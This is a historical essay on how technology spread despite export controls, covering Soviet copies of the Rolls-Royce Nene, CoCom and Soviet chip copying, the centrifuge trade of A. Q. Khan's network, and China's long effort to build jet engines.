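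Plant 45 began producing the RD-45, the Soviet copy of the Nene, in 1947. Even with an original to copy, workers needed practice to make such engines efficiently. Figures survive for the RD-500. Each engine took 20,000 hours of labour in 1947, 7,900 in November 1948 and 4,734 in March 1949. Workers made 97 RD-500s in 1948 and about 760 in 1949.

The MiG-15 first flew on 30 December 1947, powered by one of the British Nenes. Mass production began in March 1948 with the RD-45 engine. According to Hansard, by October 1949 the MiG-15 had reached Soviet fighter squadrons and factories were making an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity. The first Nenes had been delivered less than three years earlier.

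Klimov's larger engine, the VK-1, passed its state tests early in 1949, producing 2,700 kilograms of thrust against the Nene's 2,270. Stepan Mikoyan thought good blade material had made this possible by letting the engine run hotter. Veterans of the bureau remembered that Klimov had strictly forbidden them to raise the temperature and had let them increase only the airflow. Both accounts may be partly right. The airflow rose by about a tenth and the thrust by almost a fifth, so the exhaust must also have left the engine faster.

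In November 1950 the MiG-15 appeared over Korea, where it outperformed every Western fighter until the American Sabre arrived. A minister told the House of Commons that British experts had examined captured engine parts and found copies of the Nene, some developed for more thrust (Hansard, 1951). Soviet factories built about 13,000 MiG-15s in all.

### How much time the sale saved

Duncan Sandys, the minister of supply, estimated in Hansard (1953) that the sale had cut Britain's technical lead in these engines by about two years. His deputy put the lead at about five years in 1946 and three or less in 1949. Other MPs' guesses varied much more widely. One said in 1950 that the Russians had saved 10 to 12 years of research, while Arthur Woodburn said that Ministry of Supply experts had thought the Russians could learn nothing new from the engines. Emanuel Shinwell insisted that intelligence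 experts had told him something quite different from the official line.

These were party quarrels, in which Sandys was a Conservative criticising a Labour decision and Shinwell and Woodburn had served in the Labour government. Two years is more plausible than either extreme. It is hard to believe that the Russians learned nothing when they mass-produced an almost exact copy. The figure of 10 to 12 years counts the research Britain had done, but the Soviet Union would not have started from nothing, because it had the German engines and Arkhip Lyulka had been designing Soviet jet engines for years.

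George Wigg, a Labour MP who consulted engineers, argued in 1953 that the real secret was the know-how, which the Russians could not get even with the engine in hand. He was right that the engine alone did not provide it, but Soviet engineers could supply much of it themselves because they already worked in a large aircraft industry. Klimov had built French engines under licence in the 1930s, and according to Sukhanovsky, one of Klimov's wartime engines powered 90% of Soviet fighters. Tupolev could draw on hundreds of factories and on engine makers trained on Wright designs.

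No outsider controlled the inputs the Soviet Union lacked, either. It had nickel, chromium and aluminium, and it could learn to make blade alloys and gun-aiming computers. Klimov's new works in Leningrad used German and Swiss machine tools as well as Soviet ones, but nobody could have stopped the copying by withholding them. Britain's ban of March 1948 came when the RD-45 was already in production. In the simple model of theft, the inputs took little time to secure, so having the originals to copy saved much of the time that design would have taken.

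The Soviet Union gained a very good engine of a type with a limited future. The Nene used a centrifugal compressor, which flings air outwards, and The Spectator (1953) reported that British makers were already abandoning such engines. They were turning to axial compressors, which push the air straight back through many rows of blades. Soviet bombers still lacked advanced axial engines in the early 1950s, according to Engel's *We are not concerned who the buyer is* (2000). Later engines, with far more demanding hot sections, were much harder to copy from a sample, and Gilli and Gilli argue that the same is true of modern weapons in general.

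## Western export controls and Soviet copies of American chips, 1949–1991

Britain acted alone in March 1948 when it stopped selling jet engines to the Soviet Union. From 1950 it made such decisions with its allies in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris. By 1953 CoCom's 15 members were the United States, Canada, Japan and 12 European countries. They agreed on lists of goods that none of them would sell to Communist countries unless all the others consented.

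CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study for the US Congress, suggests that it rested on a gentlemen's agreement. At first, American aid kept members cooperating. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's total trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and European members wanted a shorter list of controlled goods. The list shrank from about 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, then settled at around 150.

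The embargo also had a military reason. Wallerstein and Snyder explain in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that NATO could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and conventional weapons. In December 1952 its council decided to put the quality of its forces ahead of their size. That plan would work only if the Soviet Union did not get the same technology.

### Chipmaking machines on the embargo list

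CoCom's industrial list covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) counts Soviet purchases of chipmaking machines in the early 1970s as illegal, so the machines were on the list by then. Congress wrote the Defense Science Board's emphasis on know-how, complete factories and keystone equipment into the export law of 1979.

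CoCom members often asked for exceptions to its export controls, and the value of these exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States was the strictest member but made about half of the requests, partly because its companies dominated the computer market. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members stopped proposing exceptions for the Soviet Union.

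The laws of Hong Kong, then a British colony, show how detailed the controls became. The *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988) restricted filters that could clean air to 10 or fewer particles of 0.3 micrometres or more per cubic foot. They also covered machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers two inches or more across, and automatic equipment that finds defects by comparing those patterns.

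### Copies of IBM, Intel and DEC

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies chose to build the ES series, a family of computers that used the same instructions as the IBM System/360. Western analysts called it Ryad. Sharing IBM's instructions meant the ES computers could run the many programs IBM's customers had already written. But the instructions didn't specify how to build the circuits, so the ES designers still had to work that out.

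Soviet engineers also copied the circuits of individual chips. They could strip a chip layer by layer, photograph it and redraw the layout. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, most Soviet chips were copied from Western originals. The KR580IK80A was a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor, and its makers worked the American part number into its name. Soviet engineers also copied a family of simple logic chips from Texas Instruments, and the copies went into Soviet missiles and other weapons from the mid-1970s.

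The Soviet dates here are approximate, and they mark the first appearance or early production of each copy:

| American original | Introduced | Soviet copy | Appeared | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1964 | First ES computers | 1972 | 8 |
| IBM System/370 | 1970 | Second ES generation | 1977 | 7 |
| Intel 8080 | 1974 | KR580IK80A | 1979 | 5 |
| Intel 8086 | 1978 | K1810VM86 | 1985 | 7 |
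| DEC VAX-11/730 | 1982 | SM-1700 | 1987 | 5 |

These lags are longer than the roughly three years Soviet engineers needed to copy the B-29 and the Nene. They also measure only the time until a copy existed, not how many copies the factories could make.

### Why a layout was not enough

A chip's layout is a stack of patterns. To make the chip, a factory grows a crystal of extremely pure silicon and slices it into wafers. It coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film and shines light through a *mask*, a plate that carries one of the patterns. It then etches the exposed pattern with chemicals, or uses a furnace to drive small amounts of other elements into the silicon there. The factory repeats this for every layer, lining up each pattern with the ones below it, then tests the chips, cuts them apart and packages them.

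The layout doesn't include the process recipe. Making the chip also requires a lithography machine to print the patterns, pure silicon and a *cleanroom*, a workspace with filtered air. Without the filtering, a speck of dust too small to see can break a line in the circuit and ruin the chip.

The share of chips that work is the *yield*. Suppose that fatal flaws fall on a wafer at random, with an average of F flaws per square centimetre. For a chip with an area of A square centimetres,

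yield = e^(−A × F)

where e is about 2.718. Take two imaginary factories that use the same layouts:

| Chip area | Yield with 1 flaw per cm² | Yield with 5 flaws per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 cm² | 78% | 29% |
| 1 cm² | 37% | 0.7% |

The cleaner factory gets almost three times as many working small chips from a wafer, but about 55 times as many large ones. So a factory that copes fairly well with one generation of chips may fail almost completely with a generation of larger ones. A missile programme can manage with one working chip in 100, but that yield is too low for a country that wants computers in every office. Low yield therefore affects the scale gap more than the delay to first unit.

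The American chips also kept improving. The number of transistors on a chip roughly doubled every two years, so a copy of a six-year-old design had about an eighth as many as a new one. Catching up with one generation didn't help much with the next, because finer patterns needed new lithography machines, cleaner air and better silicon. The Soviet bomb project had not faced this problem, because once its reactor in the Urals worked, it could keep making plutonium, which did not go out of date.

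Copying a chip's layout was also getting harder. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected that Soviet engineers would soon have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and master more complicated processing. It thought this might widen the gap again.

### Line X and the front companies

In March 1974 President Nixon allowed the export of somewhat more powerful computers to Communist countries but barred the largest. Weiss, who ran the study behind this decision, recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that he did not know at the time how large the Soviet organisation collecting Western technology already was. The KGB had set up Directorate T for scientific espionage in 1970, and its officers abroad were known as Line X. They travelled with Soviet trade delegations. In one agricultural delegation of 100, about a third were known or suspected intelligence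 officers.

The fullest public account of this effort is the Defense Department's 1985 report, which names no author. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that his agency had prepared it. The report describes two programmes. In one, Soviet weapons designers requested specific documents and individual pieces of hardware, and the government set aside about half a billion rubles a year to get them. In the mid-1970s the KGB received an order for technical documents on the IBM 370. Another order was for an American machine that tested memory chips. The Soviets obtained one and copied its design.

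The other programme bought machines in bulk for Soviet factories. In one year in the early 1970s it illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, which grow silicon crystals, as well as 99 diffusion furnaces, 10 machines for aligning masks and 3 chip testers. By the early 1980s the Soviets had more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, though not all of it was under embargo. They bought hundreds of tons of silicon legally before 1980, and through intermediaries after the West restricted it.

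Private traders did much of the buying. They worked for a fee or a commission, set up front companies and gave false descriptions of the goods and their destinations. American officials identified more than 300 such firms in over 30 countries. The West German trader Richard Mueller had more than 75 firms at one time. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven DEC VAX computers, useful for designing chips, through companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

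Many of the American government's details came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the material that Directorate T collected. He photographed some 4,000 KGB documents for French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. Wallerstein and Snyder write that Vetrov's material included the Soviet shopping list for 1979 to 1981, with the rubles set aside for each item, and that much of the 1985 report was based on it.

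Weiss writes that Line X had met two thirds to three quarters of its requests, while the 1985 report gives a figure of about a third a year. Both figures could be right, because unmet requests stayed open in later years and other agencies were collecting too.

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply the Soviets with items on the list, altered to pass inspection and fail later. He argued that the plan would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then have to distrust everything they had stolen. He reports that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment and that faulty turbines went into a gas pipeline. Unlike the boron that American officials had prepared for Soviet uranium in 1948, these goods apparently reached their target. However, Weiss was describing his own idea, and he gives no example of a weapon that failed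 because of it.

### Estimates of the gap

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, and attributed most of the Soviet progress to acquired Western equipment. If transistor counts doubled every two years, the lead would have fallen from 32–64 times as many transistors per chip to 4–8 times as many.

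Other estimates put Soviet industry much further behind. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* forecast no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, at least nine years after the first American company delivered one. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. The lower figure fits the dates of the Intel copies fairly well. It probably describes the best chips that Soviet factories could make, while Sagdeev seems to have meant the whole industry. The 1985 report also argued for tighter controls, and its finding that smuggled machines had halved the American lead suited that argument.

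### Machine tools for submarine propellers

In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, the Soviet Union bought production equipment and did not need to steal a design. Its shipyards had their own submarine designs, but the boats were noisy and therefore easy to track. Some of the noise came from the propellers, which are quieter when their blades are smoother and more accurately shaped.

King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba. In April 1981, Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed about 220 tonnes and could shape propellers 30 feet across. Computers controlled nine axes of movement at once. CoCom's rules barred the export of machines with three or more, so the company told the Japanese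 government that it was exporting a simpler model to help an electric power utility. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers under a similar false description. Four more machines, with five axes each, followed in 1983.

Specialists installed the controllers in a Leningrad shipyard, and the sale came with a five-year service agreement. Buyers of smuggled chipmaking machines sometimes got help setting them up, but they could hardly rely on the manufacturer for repairs.

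The sale became public in 1987. In one account, an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom after trying to blackmail his colleagues. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to Communist countries for a year, and members of Congress took sledgehammers to Toshiba products outside the Capitol. The Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Ends Pacific Tour, Cites Japan's Assurances on Safeguarding Technology* reported that Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, had agreed with the Japanese prime minister to strengthen their anti-submarine defences but would not say how.

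The alleged damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a good way to measure it. Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter before the machines arrived, although some people claimed that the machines had made them 20 times quieter. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who spied for the KGB from the late 1960s, had helped Soviet commanders learn how easily the US Navy could hear their submarines. An account posted by IUSSCAA, an association of veterans of the US Navy's underwater listening network, describes a submarine design, completed by 1975, that the Soviet navy then cancelled because quietness had become more important than speed.

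The quieter Victor III class entered service in the late 1970s, but only two of the Toshiba machines had been installed by December 1983. Larson, in *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine*, links the Victor III to Walker's spying and treats the machine tools as additional help. The Soviets had also acquired Western instruments for analysing submarine noise. The Toshiba machines may well have improved later propellers or let the shipyard make good ones faster. Noise measurements of the same type of submarine with old and new propellers would show how much the propellers improved.

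### Denied equipment or the planned economy

One of two common explanations for the Soviet lag in chips is that the embargo kept out Western chipmaking equipment. Soviet chips improved and the gap narrowed as that equipment arrived, which supports this explanation. An American intelligence estimate from 1983, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, also treats Western technology as a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers. Supercomputers fit the same pattern. The United States refused to sell them, Line X failed to get the designs, and Soviet engineers did not build one that Weiss considered comparable.

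The other explanation is the planned economy. Soviet managers had little incentive to try new methods, and secrecy stopped engineers learning from each other. Weiss thought highly of Soviet science but saw managers struggle to turn laboratory results into products of reliable quality. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe Soviet organisations bidding against each other for the same Western equipment. A truck factory, a military plant, the state tourist agency and the Olympic Committee might all want the same IBM computer.

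The planned economy doesn't fully explain the Soviet lag in chips, because the same system produced rockets, explosives and armour that matched or beat Western ones. It may have been unusually ill-suited to chips, which needed high precision, huge volumes and a new process every few years. Even without the embargo, the Soviet Union could have bought only a limited amount of Western equipment, because it was short of foreign currency. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) also points out that Stalin's refusal to join the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, had already cut the Soviet bloc off from much Western trade.

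The embargo and the weakness of Soviet industry reinforced each other. A more inventive industry could have built its own lithography machines, and the embargo, like the present controls on chipmaking tools, would then have mattered less. But even after obtaining more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment, the Soviets were still four to six years behind by the most favourable estimate. This suggests that the embargo accounted for part of the lag and that Soviet industry would have trailed without it.

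Yield records could separate the causes of the Soviet lag in chipmaking better than estimates of its overall size. Some smuggling operations may have delivered complete production lines. If a Soviet factory with one of these lines got about the same yield as a Western factory with the same machines, the shortage of equipment was the main obstacle. A much lower yield would point to management, materials or missing tacit knowledge. The years after the CoCom embargo ended in 1994 are a poorer test, because Russian chipmakers had by then also lost the planned economy's money and military orders.

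## Centrifuge components and the spread of enrichment, 1974–2010

By 1970 the gas centrifuge, a small machine, could enrich uranium more cheaply than huge gaseous diffusion plants like the one the Soviet Union had built for its early bombs.

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that powers reactors and bombs. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235 to 3–5% for a power reactor or about 90% for a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*. A centrifuge does this by spinning a uranium gas inside a hollow cylinder, the *rotor*. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall a little more than the lighter ones, so the gas nearer the middle has slightly more uranium-235. One machine raises the share very little, so a plant passes the gas through many.

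Centrifuges are hard to control because the same machines can enrich uranium for power stations or for weapons. Wood, Glaser and Kemp estimate in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) that a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make the uranium for dozens of bombs a year. Such plants also use little electricity and look like ordinary factories. John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1960 that nothing about their operation would easily reveal them (quoted in R. Scott Kemp's chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, 2014).

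### Why rotor materials became controlled goods

A faster rotor separates the gas better, but a rotor that spins too fast tears itself apart. Each piece of the wall would fly off in a straight line if the rest of the wall did not hold it in. In a thin ring, this puts the material under a stress equal to its density, ρ, times the square of the rim speed, v. The ring fails when the stress reaches the material's strength, σ. To a first approximation, the top rim speed is therefore

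v = √(σ / ρ)

Raising a centrifuge's top speed requires a material that is stronger for its weight, because thickening the rotor wall adds weight as fast as it adds strength. Doubling the ratio of strength to density raises the top rim speed by about 41%. Wood and colleagues write that a centrifuge's output grows with the fourth power of rim speed in theory and with something closer to the square in practice. In practice, then, doubling the ratio roughly doubles each machine's output.

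This is why supplier states came to control exports of very strong steel and carbon fibre, which also have many civilian uses. Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in 1971, moved from aluminium and steel centrifuges to carbon fibre ones. By 2004 its machines did up to a hundred times as much work as the early ones, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Materials account for only part of that gain, since the later machines were also longer and better designed.

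A country without the best rotor materials can still enrich uranium, but it needs more centrifuges to produce the same amount. Controls on these materials therefore affect the gap in production scale at least as much as the delay before a country's first centrifuge.

### Khan's designs and the suppliers' lists

After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch contractor working on Urenco's centrifuges, copied centrifuge blueprints to help Pakistan build a bomb. He returned home in 1975 with the designs and information about Urenco's suppliers.

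Khan had stolen much of the design for an advanced machine that was difficult to make, but he lacked important manufacturing specifications. Kemp thinks the theft probably slowed Pakistan down, because its engineers had to make compromises that removed the machine's advantages. He relies partly on the programme's former head and its chief scientist, who may have had reasons to play down Khan's contribution. The information about suppliers may have been worth more than the drawings, since Pakistan learned from it where to buy what it couldn't make.

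Two groups of supplier states were trying to control such sales. The first, the Zangger Committee, began work in 1971 under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It drew up a *trigger list* of nuclear goods, whose buyers had to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The second, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), dates from 1975, according to its *Why was the NSG created?* It included countries outside the treaty, such as France, and had its own trigger list.

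Neither list kept up with the technology. According to the Zangger Committee's own history, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), the committee did not expand its centrifuge entries until February 1984, to take account of a decade of development. That was almost nine years after Khan's theft. NTI's *Zangger Committee* describes this as the addition of the centrifuge process, but the committee's history treats it as more detail on equipment already covered. The committee's lists also have no status in international law, according to a description of the committee reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Each government has to put them into its own export rules.

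A bigger gap was that the lists covered only goods made specially for nuclear use. A buyer could order many of the other parts for a centrifuge plant from ordinary engineering firms. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt a separate list of *dual-use* goods, which have both nuclear and other uses, until 1992.

### Pakistan shops for inverters

Pakistan used this gap to buy inverters, devices that control the electricity supply to motors. In 1978 the British government discovered that Pakistan was trying to buy them from the British operations of Emerson Electric, an American company.

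British officials did not want to block Pakistan's inverter order only for Pakistan to place it elsewhere. Nonproarchive's *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a note in which they proposed approaching the governments of other possible suppliers, partly to protect the British manufacturer's position. They expected Pakistan to take much longer to learn to make inverters than to buy them. But Nonproarchive's *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes other papers in the same file, which acknowledge that Pakistan already had the necessary technology and that a delay might be the best Britain could achieve.

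In November 1978 Britain announced a ban on inverter exports and asked other governments to follow. The United States sent its own appeal to members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the first of about 300 such messages in three years. The National Security Archive (2011), which published the American telegrams, concludes that the British ban was "too little, too late". At least one shipment had already left. A month after the ban, the CIA warned that Pakistan might get the main parts it still lacked. Khan later said that his team had first enriched uranium earlier that year. If so, Pakistan had its first working unit after about three years and was now buying parts for a larger plant.

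The same diplomacy worked much better against the plutonium extraction plant that France had agreed to build for Pakistan. France pulled out of the contract in 1978, and the unfinished building stood empty for decades. France alone controlled that supply, while Pakistan could look for centrifuge parts in a dozen countries. Some of those countries' governments saw no problem. A West German diplomat assured the Americans that his country's export controls were more than adequate after Pakistan had already made significant purchases there.

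American officials hoped that export controls, guided by intelligence, would delay Pakistan's programme and raise its costs, but they did not expect to stop it altogether.

### Libya buys a plant it cannot run

Khan later sold centrifuge technology to other countries through a network of middlemen and workshops. Libya, one of the customers, let inspectors examine nearly everything after it gave up its programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives an unusually complete account of what Libya received.

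Libya had enough uranium after importing 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981. In the early 1980s it hired a foreign expert to help its technicians develop a centrifuge, but when he left in 1992 they still had no working machine. Khan had offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official declined because he thought it required more industrial and scientific capacity than Libya had.

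Between 1989 and 1991, Libya bought information on Khan's first centrifuge model, and its officials later felt they had overpaid. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Its engineers first ran a single machine successfully in October 2000, at least nine years after Libya bought the information. They had not finished connecting any group of centrifuges when Libya moved the equipment in April 2002 for security reasons.

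Meanwhile Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a second, better model. According to Dawn, the first model had an aluminium rotor and the second a steel one. The network spread the manufacturing over several countries, and the Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004) describes how one of the network's middlemen commissioned parts from a new factory in Malaysia. Components began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. Libya received thousands of them but no rotating parts, which depended most on strong material and precise manufacture.

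In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Libya told the IAEA that it had never worked on them. The agency found no sign that it had, and concluded that Libya lacked the ability to design or make weapon components.

In October 2003 Western authorities seized a ship, the BBC China, that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya, which had not enriched any uranium, announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The seizure is unlikely to be the only reason, because Libya also gained relief from sanctions and better relations with the West. Another shipment of parts still arrived in March 2004, as Business Recorder reported, and Libya told the inspectors about it. Most of the equipment then went to the United States.

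### Iraq, Iran and North Korea

Iraq began its centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987 and made little progress until several disaffected German engineers joined. Khan also offered his services, but Iraq suspected a trap and declined. With the Germans' help, Iraqi engineers built a modified version of an old Urenco design and tested it just before the American-led coalition attacked in January 1991. Other countries learned of the centrifuge programme only after the war. Because the war stopped the programme, no one can know how soon Iraq would have had a working plant.

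Iran got its first blueprints and components from Khan's network in 1987. It later bought parts for roughly 500 centrifuges, ran small tests with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002, and then manufactured centrifuges at home. In April 2006 it announced that a group of 164 centrifuges had produced tiny amounts of low-enriched uranium. Some of the delay was political, because Iran suspended enrichment from late 2003 to January 2006 while it negotiated with other countries.

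North Korea bought centrifuge-related materials abroad and sent visitors to Pakistan, but American intelligence could not confirm that it had a serious programme. As late as 2008 Wood and colleagues wrote that no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged, but North Korea revealed one in 2010. By then it too had moved from buying finished machines to making parts at home.

| Country | Design or outside help | First enriched uranium | Interval |
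|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | 1978, by Khan's account | About 3 years |
| Iraq | After 1987 | No working plant by January 1991 | – |
| Libya | 1989–1991 | None by December 2003 | At least 12 years without success |
| Iran | 1987 | 2006, after small tests in 1999 and 2002 | About 19 years |
| North Korea | Date unknown | Date unknown; plant revealed in 2010 | – |

Pakistan, Libya and Iran all worked from versions of the same stolen technology, so the designs alone cannot explain why their results differed so much. Pakistan started when controls were weakest and had Khan himself in charge of the work. Libya achieved much less, even though it received many more finished parts.

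### Kemp's count of centrifuge programmes

These famous cases all involve smuggling. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (*International Security*, 2014) instead examines the whole history of centrifuge development. It covers 20 countries and, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, 21 programmes. For the study, Kemp interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

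Fourteen of the 20 countries had, without foreign assistance, developed a centrifuge suitable for making weapons material. (Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, puts the number at 13.) Most of these countries never built a bomb. Sweden, Italy, Australia and Japan developed centrifuges, mainly in the 1960s and 1970s.

The teams were small. The American and British programmes that started in 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff each, and both had a design ready for mass production after about 15 months. Australia's was the slowest independent programme, taking almost six years with three to six people. Programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11.

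Kemp concludes that technology was once a real barrier, but that this barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. He argues that nearly any country could now build a basic centrifuge and that export controls cannot stop it, so governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) shows that he does not want to abolish the controls. He thinks they still limit the spread of better centrifuges and add to the troubles of a badly organised programme such as Libya's.

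An older American study supports part of his case. Union Carbide, an Atomic Energy Commission contractor, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need outside help to do it quickly. The National Security Archive published the declassified report.

In Kemp's figures, "without foreign assistance" means without direct help. Almost all the programmes that began after 1960 started from reports that the US government had published on a Soviet machine, so the figures do not show that stolen or published designs are useless. Washington tried to make the subject secret in 1960, but the reports were already in circulation. Because so much of the basic design was public, a theft could save only a little design time.

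The average of 25 months also measures only the time to a design ready for manufacture, not to a working plant or enough enriched uranium for a bomb. It comes from programmes that succeeded, many of them in rich industrial countries. Kemp reasons that better tools and more published information have since made the same task feasible for poorer countries. That is plausible, but Libya spent about a decade on its own centrifuge, with a foreign expert's help, and failed. Kemp attributes such failures to poor organisation rather than missing technology.

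### Whether the controls bought time

Unlike Sweden and Australia, the countries that most worried other governments bought centrifuge parts abroad. A presentation titled *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea concentrated on these purchases and could not make centrifuges by themselves. Matthew Kroenig and David Albright similarly argued at a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event that states seeking nuclear weapons rarely build their programmes alone. Kemp replies that several of these countries had started their own centrifuge work before they turned to foreign suppliers, and would probably have succeeded without them. Nobody can test whether they would have, because they bought the parts once suppliers offered them.

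Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market*, gives suppliers more credit for limiting proliferation. She argues that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapon when suppliers act as a cartel, and that this is why there are nine nuclear-armed states instead of the 25 or more some analysts once predicted. But scarce supplies cannot explain why countries like Sweden and Italy, which had working centrifuges, did not go on to build weapons. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins suggests that most NPT members believe keeping to the treaty benefits their security and don't want an arms race with their neighbours.

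Nuclear weapons projects have also become slower and less successful, which is surprising if the technology is getting easier. According to *The threat of nuclear proliferation*, which updates figures from a book by Jacques Hymans, the early projects all succeeded and took about seven years on average, but only three of the ten later ones succeeded. Tighter controls and weak management may both explain this, but their effects are hard to separate because a badly run programme depends more on buying finished parts.

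There is better evidence that secret purchasing exposed programmes. Western intelligence was watching Khan, so his customers attracted attention too. Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's volume cites an American commission, which found that a disproportionate share of US intelligence on Libya's programme concerned its purchases and that little was known about the work inside the country. A German engineer in Khan's network also led investigators to South Africa's secret centrifuges. However, Libya's programme still went unnoticed for about 16 years.

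Programmes that bought little abroad stayed hidden longer. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States did not learn of the Soviet plants until Russia disclosed them about 34 years later. American analysts were also unsure for almost two decades whether China had centrifuges. Kemp therefore worries that closing the black market could lead states to make their own parts, leaving intelligence agencies with much less to find.

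## China's long effort to build fighter and airliner engines, 1975–2026

In December 1975 Rolls-Royce sold China a licence to make the Spey Mk 202, the jet engine that powered Britain's Phantom fighters, along with the machinery for the production line. Britain put the sale through outside CoCom, although several members, including the United States, had reservations.

China now had drawings, machines and a willing teacher, which was more help than theft would have provided. According to *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, people expected China to start making its own version, the WS-9, in about ten years, but the production line did not turn out homegrown engines until 2013. China Defense Blog's *JH-7A's WS-9 Qinling engine* (2010), citing the Chinese military's newspaper, reports that the WS-9 was already fully Chinese-made by spring 2009. The 2009 date is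 probably better for the first all-Chinese engine, because that report appeared at the time. Either way, the work took more than 30 years.

Manufacturing problems explain only part of the delay. In 1982 The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (5)* called the Speys built at Xi'an expensive failures that the air force would not buy. They were too small for bombers and too large for fighters, because China had apparently bought the engine before designing an aircraft for it. Officials were trying to persuade the navy to use them in patrol boats. Without a customer, the factory had little reason to replace imported parts. The WS-9 got a proper use only later, in the JH-7 fighter-bomber.

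### What had changed since the 1940s

Soviet engineers who copied the Nene engine in the 1940s had the most trouble with the blade alloy. Western engine makers later added several manufacturing steps that are even harder than the alloy to work out from a finished part.

Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals. When the metal is hot and under load, the crystals slide along their boundaries, and cracks start there. A *single-crystal* blade has no such boundaries. To make one, a foundry pours molten nickel alloy into a ceramic mould on a chilled plate, then slowly lowers the mould out of the furnace. Crystals grow upwards from the cold end, and a narrow spiral passage lets only one through into the blade. If the temperature or the lowering speed is slightly wrong, stray crystals form and the foundry has to scrap the blade.

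The blade is also hollow. The foundry casts it around a ceramic core, then dissolves the core to leave winding channels inside the metal. Air from the compressor flows through the channels and out of tiny holes, spreading a cooler film over the surface. The gas around the blade can then be hotter than the alloy's melting point. A ceramic coating, usually zirconia with some of the rare earth yttrium, further slows the flow of heat into the metal. The coating has to survive thousands of heating and cooling cycles without flaking off.

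The disc that holds the blades runs cooler than they do, but it carries the pull of all of them, and if the disc bursts, the engine casing cannot contain the pieces. The strongest disc alloys separate into uneven patches when a large casting cools, so makers spray the molten alloy into fine powder, which freezes too fast to separate. They then press and forge the powder into a disc. A speck of ceramic dirt in the powder can start a crack in the disc.

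Engineers who cut up an engine to copy it can't tell from the pieces how fast the foundry lowered the mould or how many blades it threw away.

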